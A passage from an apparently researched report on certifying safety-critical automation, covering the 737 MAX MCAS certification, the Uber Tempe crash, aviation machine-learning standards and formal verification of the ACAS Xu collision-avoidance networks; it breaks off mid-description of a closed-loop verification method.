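The simulator tests could not expose the problem with these assumptions. Boeing simulated the way MCAS would move the stabiliser, but not the sensor fault that caused the movement. In a real aircraft, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed. So besides diagnosing a moving stabiliser, as the test pilots had, the accident crews had to work out which of several alarms to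 deal with first.

Another Boeing analysis covered failures of the angle-of-attack sensors, but only the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, nobody examined the new effects of a false reading from one sensor while the other worked normally, which is what happened on both flights.

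JATR also questioned how Boeing calculated the probability of an MCAS failure. The limit for a failure classed as "hazardous" is 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failing by 10⁻³, a figure for how likely the aircraft was to be in certain parts of its flight envelope, so the system's own failure probability only had to be 10⁻⁴ or lower. The panel thought the 10⁻³ figure was meant for selecting flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

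### Boeing's certification work for the FAA

The FAA can authorise a manufacturer to do certification work on its behalf, with the manufacturer's employees reviewing the company's own designs. Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work because they need the expertise. For the MAX, the FAA at first delegated the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the certification plans to Boeing, and later delegated more. It initially kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated that too.

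Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it was responsible for all of Boeing's airliner programmes and had 45 people, including 24 engineers. JATR found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Company procedure required these employees to try to solve any difficulty internally before taking it to the FAA's specialists.

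The paperwork made independent review even harder. Many certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. JATR concluded that FAA technical staff could not have learned from these documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that decides on pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

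JATR held that even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the authority stays sufficiently involved, but it believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they treated the MAX as a version of an older aircraft. Stricter enforcement of those rules would therefore not have brought the sensor back into the assessment.

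### Tempe: a pedestrian with no past

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the system's records.

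| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
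| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; a warning sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman early, when the car was still about 107 metres away. The system needed her earlier positions to predict where she was going, but it discarded them whenever her classification changed. It then relied on a typical goal for the new class, predicting that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. So although she was walking steadily across the road, the system kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel alongside the car.

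Even a correct classification might not have been enough. The system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere only if it tracked the person continuously as a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The limits were 7 metres per second squared for deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed for its rate of change. Under these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres per second (45 mph). It still had about 48 metres 2.5 seconds before impact, but little more than 20 metres when the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

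In an emergency that called for harder braking than this, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If a collision still looked unavoidable within the limits after that, the system sounded a warning and slowed gradually, rather than braking as hard as it was allowed to, which would have softened the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

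The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. No certifier had approved the automated system. Federal guidance was voluntary, and Arizona did not even require companies to submit a statement of compliance if a person was in the test car.

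### The Volvo's own brakes

The XC90 came with emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's system took control. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command took priority if both systems tried to brake. Each reason made sense to the engineers involved, but switching off the braking removed a safeguard that ordinary drivers of the car had.

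Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking active, varying the woman's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. In 17 of 20 variations, the car avoided her without any action by the driver. It did not have to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates the system's performance. However, a physical test had a similar result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, sent a standard XC90 towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

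After the crash, Uber worked around both conflicts by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command should have priority. It also made its own system keep an object's tracking history when the classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its newer software, the system identified the pedestrian at about 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation included other changes, so it does not show how much the tracking fix contributed.

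Machine learning explains only part of this accident. Unstable classifications are an expected error in learned perception, and more training might have made them rarer. But engineers had decided to discard the tracking history, delay the brakes and switch off Volvo's system. A rule that kept the woman's earlier positions could have shown that she was crossing the road, even if the system never classified her consistently.

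### Which audits could have caught the failures

| System | What an audit of the part could have found | What required an audit of the integration |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The unprotected conversions and the lack of any stated limit on velocity | Ariane 5's flight exceeded the limit, and the same error would shut down both units |
| 737 MAX | MCAS could act on one sensor, and its safety assessment was out of date | One false reading could move the stabiliser repeatedly while other alarms distracted the crew |
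| Uber's test car | The discarded tracking history, the missing expectation that people cross away from crosswalks, and the braking delay | Engaging Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking and left an inattentive operator as the backup |

The middle column was written with hindsight. An auditor of the inertial unit would have had to question one value among many, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that reviewers cannot easily spot such design errors. A finding's severity also depends on the whole system. An auditor who knew that MCAS could act on one sensor would still have had to consider the cockpit, with all its alarms, to judge whether "major" was the right class.

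Some integration audits require much more work than others. For Ariane 5, engineers mainly needed to compare the planned trajectory with a limit that the supplier could have stated. For the MAX, Boeing would have needed to simulate the sensor fault with all its effects and test how pilots responded without warning. In Tempe, a list of the safety functions that each system disabled in the other would have revealed the lack of emergency braking, although making both systems work together took further engineering.

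Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, treat the 737 MAX crashes as integration failures and warn that AI developers have fewer safeguards than the aircraft industry. They reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model, and nearly two-thirds of these proposed an approach without applying it. They also cite a finding that 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 per cent target the full system. They argue that assessors have to test the whole system to find system-level faults. Aviation already had established integration audits when the FAA certified the MAX, so requiring them is not enough. The audits also have to cover old parts whose failures a new function makes more dangerous.

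## A neural network that recommends cruising altitude, and the aviation rules being written around it

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, picked a function called Recommended Cruise Level when it set out to certify its first neural network. The function suggests an altitude, and the pilots decide whether to fly there. This gives it much less control over the aircraft than MCAS, which could tilt a control surface without the pilots' approval.

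A jet gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its most economical altitude rises during the flight. Wind and air temperature also affect that altitude. A conventional program can calculate it, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the algorithm needs a lot of computing. Collins replaced the algorithm with a compact neural network, which calculates the altitude in a fixed series of simple arithmetic steps. The network gave pilots no new capability. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, quotes Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, as telling a conference panel that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". The company worked on the project with the FAA for more than a year.

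### Why Collins started at level D

Recommended Cruise Level has design assurance level (DAL) D, the level for software whose failure can have only minor effects. A poor suggestion mostly wastes fuel. The pilots still have to check it against the aircraft's altitude limits and ask air traffic control for clearance before they climb.

Level D also exempts the developer from the objectives that suit neural networks worst. Under DO-178C, the developer of level D software must test the finished program against its high-level requirements. At level C and above, the developer must also write low-level requirements, trace them to the source code and measure structural coverage, which reveals little about a neural network. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reviews the level D objectives and concludes that a learned component can meet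 them, despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and conventional software development. The Collins project could therefore try out new evidence about data and training without settling what should replace traceability and coverage at level C.

The FAA required the network to meet all the requirements of level D, even though it was only one piece of a larger program. But its assignment to that level is valid only for this use. If an aircraft maker let the autopilot climb to the recommended altitude without the pilot's approval, the same network would need a new hazard assessment, as MCAS did when Boeing extended it to low speeds.

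### An agreed method, but no approved product

Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The paper also described the training data, how the company had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings. It included test results for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA handled the proposal with an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle a question that existing rules and guidance leave open. The approved paper, number SP06883WI-Q, records a means of compliance for the neural-network version of Recommended Cruise Level. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for individual aircraft parts and equipment.

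Collins and the FAA agree on what evidence would show that such a network complies, but this agreement doesn't establish that any particular unit does. For that, Collins has to build the equipment, produce the evidence and obtain a TSO authorization. Someone then has to get approval to install it in a particular aircraft model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agreement but no approved equipment. Ford told the panel that the company had "proved it could be done", which fairly describes the agreement but does not mean that any airline flies with the network.

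Judging by EASA's own accounts, Europe has no publicly announced approval either. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw reported in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft carried no AI components in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Yet when EASA (2026) described its AI work to a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it listed guidance, research and a rule proposal, but no approved system.

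Recommended Cruise Level is also an unusually easy network to check. Suppose it takes five inputs, such as weight and temperature, and a tester tries 20 values of each. A computer can quickly run through all 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations, and the old algorithm can supply the right answer for every one. By contrast, there are 256^10,000 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, and no algorithm can supply the right answer for each. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins went further and proved error limits for a small avionics network, but doesn't say what the network does.

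### What the machine-learning constituent includes

When an agreement covers only one function, the next applicant has to repeat much of the same work. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, which includes companies, universities and aviation authorities, has been writing a general method. It will be published as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The draft centers on the machine-learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, defines this as a bounded set of one or more learned models, together with the data processing they need to run, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". A constituent may be hardware, software or both.

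The data processing belongs inside the boundary because a model is useless without it. Suppose Collins trained its network on weights in kilograms and the aircraft's computer supplied them in pounds. A 60-tonne jet would appear to weigh about 132 tonnes. The code might meet all its requirements and the numbers in the trained model might all be correct, but the recommendation would still be wrong. An assessor who examines the constituent as a whole has a good chance of catching the mismatch.

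The draft divides constituents into two categories by how they relate to items, the aviation term for pieces of software or hardware that engineers develop and verify separately.

- A category 1 constituent contains several items. For example, a camera system for spotting other aircraft might have one program to prepare the images, a special chip to run the network and another program to turn the network's output into positions.
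- A category 2 constituent is part of a single item. An altitude network might be a few hundred lines inside a flight-management program that is otherwise conventional.

In both categories, the rest of the aircraft follows the existing standards. The committee wanted to fill one gap without disturbing them.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the details of each part, and up the right side from testing the parts to testing the aircraft. In 2020, EASA and the company Daedalean added a second V for machine learning, which makes a W. The draft standard uses the same shape. For an altitude network, the work might go as follows, with illustrative figures.

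1. System engineers work out what a wrong recommendation could do, assign level D and define the operational design domain, such as aircraft weights from 45 to 75 tonnes.
2. They write the constituent's requirements and decide which parts to learn from data. One requirement might be that the network agrees with the reference calculation to within 500 feet in 99 of 100 cases. Another might be that it gives no recommendation for weights outside the stated range.
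3. The data team collects or generates examples, checks their quality and divides them into sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
4. The developers choose the network's structure, then train and optimise it.
5. Reviewers validate the requirements, which in aviation means checking that they are correct and complete. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for something else, the tuning of a model on a separate set of examples, so the two professions can easily misunderstand each other.
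6. Testers verify that the datasets, the data processing and the trained model meet the requirements.
7. Software and hardware engineers turn the trained model into items for the aircraft's computer, under the usual standards.
8. They integrate the items, confirm that the result still behaves like the trained model, and test it in the system against the requirements from step 1.

Steps 2 to 6 form the learning V, and the last two steps lead back to ordinary avionics.

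The check in step 8 is necessary because developers train a network on powerful computers, using programming languages and tools that may be unsuitable for an aircraft. The installed version may store its numbers less precisely or do the arithmetic in a different order. This usually changes the output very little, but even a small change can alter the recommendation. Suppose the aircraft may cruise at 35,000 or 37,000 feet and the software picks whichever is nearer to the network's output. If the trained model gives 35,990 feet and the installed version gives 36,010 feet for the same flight, the recommendation changes from 35,000 to 37,000 feet.

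Bezzecchi and colleagues write that nobody can verify this fidelity by examining items individually. In the camera system, for example, tests show that the first program prepares images within its permitted tolerance and that the chip multiplies correctly. But neither item contains the whole model, so the model's behaviour appears only when an image passes through all the items. Small deviations within each item's tolerance can add up.

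Once installed, the network no longer changes. Ford calls it deterministic because the same input always gives the same output. For a frozen network like this, that is more accurate than the description in EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, which says AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". But a deterministic network can still be wrong, and if it gives a bad recommendation for some combination of weight and temperature, it will repeat it on every flight with that combination.

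### What the first issue covers, and when it may appear

The first issue of ED-324 / ARP6983 covers only models that developers train offline with supervised learning, meaning from examples with known right answers, and that do not learn in service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. The highest level it permits is DAL C, with corresponding limits for air traffic systems, so developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment leads to level A or B. This excludes any network that could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure on its own, regardless of its test results.

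The first issue also excludes information security and human factors. Omitting human factors matters even for an altitude network, because its low assurance level depends partly on pilots noticing bad advice. EUROCAE lists separate reports on both subjects.

The committee has repeatedly postponed publication. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the target as the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group now lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

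A report of worked use cases, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, is now due in mid-2027, so the first companies to apply the standard may have to do so without the committee's examples. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due at the same time. Models trained this way learn by trial and error from rewards, so there may be no set of right answers to compare them with.

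### EASA's objectives for learned systems

EASA has published its expectations without waiting for the committee, in a series of concept papers that began in 2021 with guidance for systems that assist people. The second issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, followed in March 2024 and is 283 pages long.

The levels in its title describe how people and AI share the work. At Level 0, AI processes information without interacting directly with the user or influencing decisions. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it decides or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. Recommended Cruise Level would fall under Level 1.

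These AI levels differ from assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure can cause. A network that only shows the pilot where the runway is in fog would also be at Level 1, but an error could destroy the aircraft. EASA has said it will initially accept only applications that have no learned items at assurance level A or B, the same limit as in the draft standard.

EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show, with enough confidence for the intended use, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting constituent must also perform as required on new inputs.

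The applicant has to define what complete, accurate and correctly labelled data means for its case, then verify that the datasets meet those definitions and suit the operational domain. Records must link each version of the model to the data and training run that produced it. If an airline later reports strange recommendations at very low temperatures, engineers can use them to see whether the training data contained any such flights. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year research project, includes a grid for choosing methods to check whether data are complete and representative, including for rare cases.

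The applicant must also state a quantifiable limit on generalisation, which is roughly how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the examples used to develop it. This requires task-specific metrics and a test set independent of the training data. The applicant might be able to prove such a limit for an altitude network, but for most image networks the limit will depend on statistics.

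Robustness concerns inputs that are slightly wrong or unusual. If a sensor reports the temperature half a degree too high, the recommended altitude should hardly change. The applicant also has to examine adverse conditions, such as a missing wind reading.

EASA divides explainability by audience. Developers and certifiers need enough insight to trace and justify the model's behaviour, while pilots need an explanation they can use when they receive a recommendation, for example that staying low avoids a stronger headwind above. If nobody can fully explain how the model works, EASA expects additional safety measures. It also wants systems to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigations.

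The applicant must identify the computers and software used for training, but needs to qualify them only if it wants credit for the claim that they reliably produce a safe model. EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the frozen model. Its 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to AI-based tools that organisations use, saying that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

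### What applicants have to follow today

A concept paper is guidance, but EASA can make its objectives mandatory for a project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for a design that existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA issued it after an applicant proposed to include a neural network in a system, because the rules for small aeroplanes did not adequately address explainability or the assessment of ethical questions. The condition requires applicants to comply with every applicable objective in the first concept paper, from 2021. EASA did not consult separately on the condition because it had already held a ten-week public consultation on the concept paper.

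EASA published its first proposal for general rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal gives detailed specifications for trustworthy Level 1 and 2 AI in aviation, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and refers to the draft of ED-324. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring this general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, 2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reports that EASA had yet to reply to comments on the first proposal.

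On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to more autonomous systems (Level 3), reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, meaning AI that works with explicit rules and logic. EASA (2026) says the new issue opens the way to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA is now drafting guidance for techniques that the first issue of the industry standard will not cover.

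| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing airworthiness rules | In force | Every applicant |
| EASA's special condition on machine learning | Final since April 2022 | Applicants to whose projects EASA applies it |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance | Nobody, unless EASA makes its objectives a condition of a project |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments were due by 12 August 2026 | Nobody |
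| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | Nobody |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Nobody |
| FAA's AI roadmap | Published strategy, 2024 | Nobody |
| FAA issue paper for Recommended Cruise Level | Approved | Collins, if it uses the agreed method |

Publishing ED-324 / ARP6983 would not make it binding either. EUROCAE hopes that authorities will recognise it as a means of compliance, as they did with DO-178C. Even then, applicants could propose another method.

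### Two routes to a common method

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as standards-first and the American one as applications-first. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and wanted terminology, policy and objectives in place before it approved anything. The FAA started looking at machine learning in aircraft around 2021 or 2022, held technical meetings with industry, and published a roadmap in 2024. It prefers to work through real projects and write general guidance later.

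The FAA roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The agency will approve only learned systems at first, beginning with low-criticality functions. It also wants to gain experience where the risk to the public is lower, such as on drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights. The FAA intends to keep existing methods where they work. It also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility has to stay with the designers.

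A case-by-case agreement gives one applicant an answer about a real product and shows the regulator which evidence engineers can produce. But the answer may depend on features of that product. If the next applicant brings a neural network that processes camera images and has no reference algorithm, little of the Collins agreement may apply. A standard gives every applicant the same starting point, but its drafters have to decide what evidence to require before their ideas have been tested on many products. The repeated postponements of ED-324 / ARP6983 show how long that can take.

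Each authority also uses the other's method. EASA's special condition arose from a particular project, and the FAA's roadmap relies on industry standards for the long term. The main problem is that a company selling in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose employers would bear this cost, recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which the FAA and EASA accept each other's findings. Until then, they advise companies to develop learned components that can meet the stricter of the two requirements on each point.

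### Is a careful process enough?

The FAA has a more fundamental objection to ED-324 / ARP6983. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers make a model and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. It has proposed six characteristics of a trained model, and it expects applicants to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. For an altitude network, they would mean roughly this:

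- Precision: how closely the recommendations match the right answers in the data used for modelling.
- Behaviour: what the network does inside its operational design domain, and also outside it, for example when the aircraft weighs 80 tonnes and the training data stopped at 75.
- Expected error: how far off its predictions are likely to be in use, measured statistically.
- Level of confidence: a statistical measure of how good the calculated output is.
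- Sensitivity: how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Another 100 kilograms of fuel should not lower the recommendation by 4,000 feet.
- Data completeness: whether the modelling data cover the full range of valid inputs.

The FAA's concern is reasonable. A team can follow every step, hold every review and still train a poor network. Converting a good network to run on the aircraft's computer can also make it perform worse. And the certification documents for MCAS gave the FAA's specialists too little information about what it could do.

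In its presentation to the FAA, the committee replied that the draft controls more than paperwork. Under the draft, engineers set performance and data quality requirements for the whole system, and the objectives become stricter as the possible effects become more severe. The limit at level C and the ban on learning in service reduce the risk further. The committee calls its approach performance-based because it equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. It also holds that a deployed model is ordinary software, which either qualifies or does not.

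Some of the FAA's characteristics cannot be determined from the finished network alone. Data completeness is the clearest example, since a trained network does not contain a list of its training examples. The precision score will also be too high if the developers used the test cases during training, even by accident, and someone who receives only the network and the score has no way to know.

It therefore helps to start from what an assessor needs to know and ask where the evidence could come from.

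| What the assessor needs to know | What tests of the installed network can show | What development records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Are the recommendations accurate? | The error on a large set of test flights | Whether the developers kept those flights out of training |
| Are the reference answers right? | Nothing, since a perfect copy of a faulty calculation gets a perfect score | How engineers checked the reference calculation |
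| Do the data cover the intended conditions? | Weak spots, if a tester happens to try them | Which weights, temperatures and winds the data contain |
| Does the network overreact to small changes? | The change in output when a tester varies each input | Little |
| Is this the model that passed the tests? | Whether its outputs match those of the trained model | Which version the engineers tested and how they converted it |

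For Recommended Cruise Level, an assessor who had to choose between testing the installed network and reviewing the records would do better with testing, because the network has few inputs and the old algorithm supplies the expected answers. A regulator could generate its own test cases without seeing the training data, and would need the records mainly to confirm that the old algorithm was right.

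This is much harder for the systems that aircraft makers want to build next. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told the panel with Ford that his company's autonomy software uses machine learning for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. He said developers have to prove that their training data represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet. There is no older program for obstacle detection that can give the right answer for every image. An assessor would still test the installed detector, but the result would mean little without records of where the test images came from and who labelled them.

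## A collision-avoidance network: what proof and testing establish

An assessor would want much stronger evidence for a network that tells a drone how to avoid other aircraft than for the altitude network, because a mistake could cause a collision rather than burn extra fuel. Researchers have spent about ten years studying a set of such networks, built as an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the member of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X family for unmanned aircraft.

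### A two-gigabyte table and 45 small networks

ACAS Xu was designed to look up its advice in a table. The designers calculated the table by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action in each situation. The table has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
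- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

For each combination, the table contains a score for each of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are a weak turn to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right, at 3 degrees per second.

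The table has 120 million combinations and 600 million scores, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180. The goal was something under 120 megabytes, which would fit on older avionics computers and avoid the cost of certifying new ones.

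The first network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The researchers then trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each network receives the other five inputs, and the set runs slightly faster than the table.

The researchers compared the table with the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally with no vertical separation. There were about 147 per million encounters with the table and about 145 with the final networks. An earlier version of the networks had 185. The networks can perform better than the table they approximate because their outputs vary smoothly between its grid points, whereas the table uses the nearest point.

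These networks became a standard test for verification tools. They are small but have a real safety function, and their inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write requirements such as "if the intruder is close and straight ahead, turn".

### How to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a requirement holds for every input in a stated range. Even the 3.2 million test cases a computer could run for the altitude network leave untested inputs between them, which a proof also covers.

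The ACAS Xu networks consist of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with one input x and two neurons. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the output is their sum:

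y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier could proceed as follows.

1. It calculates bounds. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This does not prove the requirement, because the calculation ignores the fact that the two neurons cannot both reach 1 at once.
2. It splits the problem at x = 0. If x is zero or more, the second neuron gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
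3. If x is negative, the first neuron gives 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The requirement holds in both cases, and the proof is complete.

Now suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.5. In the first case y = x, so the verifier looks for an x above 0.5 and finds a counterexample, say 0.75, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

Splitting soon becomes impractical because each additional neuron can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex tool avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may break some of the network's rules and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing its values five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10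 per cent of the neurons often settled the rest.

### What Katz and colleagues proved and refuted

They checked ten requirements, some on a single network and others on most or all of the 45.

| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
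| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| 3. If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | Proved for all |
| 4. The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the drone | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
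| 6 and 10. If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 each | Both proved |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
| 9. If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is "strong left", even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved |

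The researchers decided that the behaviour behind the second refutation was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The requirement was therefore too strict. The counterexample to requirement 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

The proved requirements are narrower than they sound. Requirement 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Even at the minimum speeds, the two aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second and meet in less than a second, so a turn of 3 degrees per second can hardly change the outcome. The requirement also doesn't specify which of the four turns the network should advise.

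### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, and the runner-up was a tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University had created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent.

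The 2026 competition still included ACAS Xu, with a six-hour limit for all 186 problems, or about two minutes each. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours on requirement 1 alone. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. However, problems about image networks are often much narrower. A typical one is to determine whether any change to the pixels of a single image, up to a small limit, can alter its label.

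An assessor who receives a proof from such a tool must also consider whether the tool is right. A counterexample is easy to check, but a report that none exists may be the result of a bug. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. If tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample.

Rounding is another problem, because many tools reason as if the network calculated with exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. Katz and colleagues measured and limited the rounding errors in Reluplex, but said this did not guarantee that its answers were correct. The competition tightened its rules on counterexamples for 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on details of the software that runs the network.

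### Collisions despite the proofs

A requirement such as "turn if the intruder is straight ahead" concerns one output at one moment. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether the aircraft avoid each other. They used closed-loop verification, which accounts for how each advisory changes the drone's course and how the new positions become the networks' next inputs.

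The assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight ahead at constant speed. A real system would face worse conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

Their method works backwards from a collision:

1. Divide all the possible near mid-air collisions into small groups by position, heading, speed and previous advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 groups.
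2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations, rounded to a grid so that there are only finitely many of them. Keep the situations in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision.
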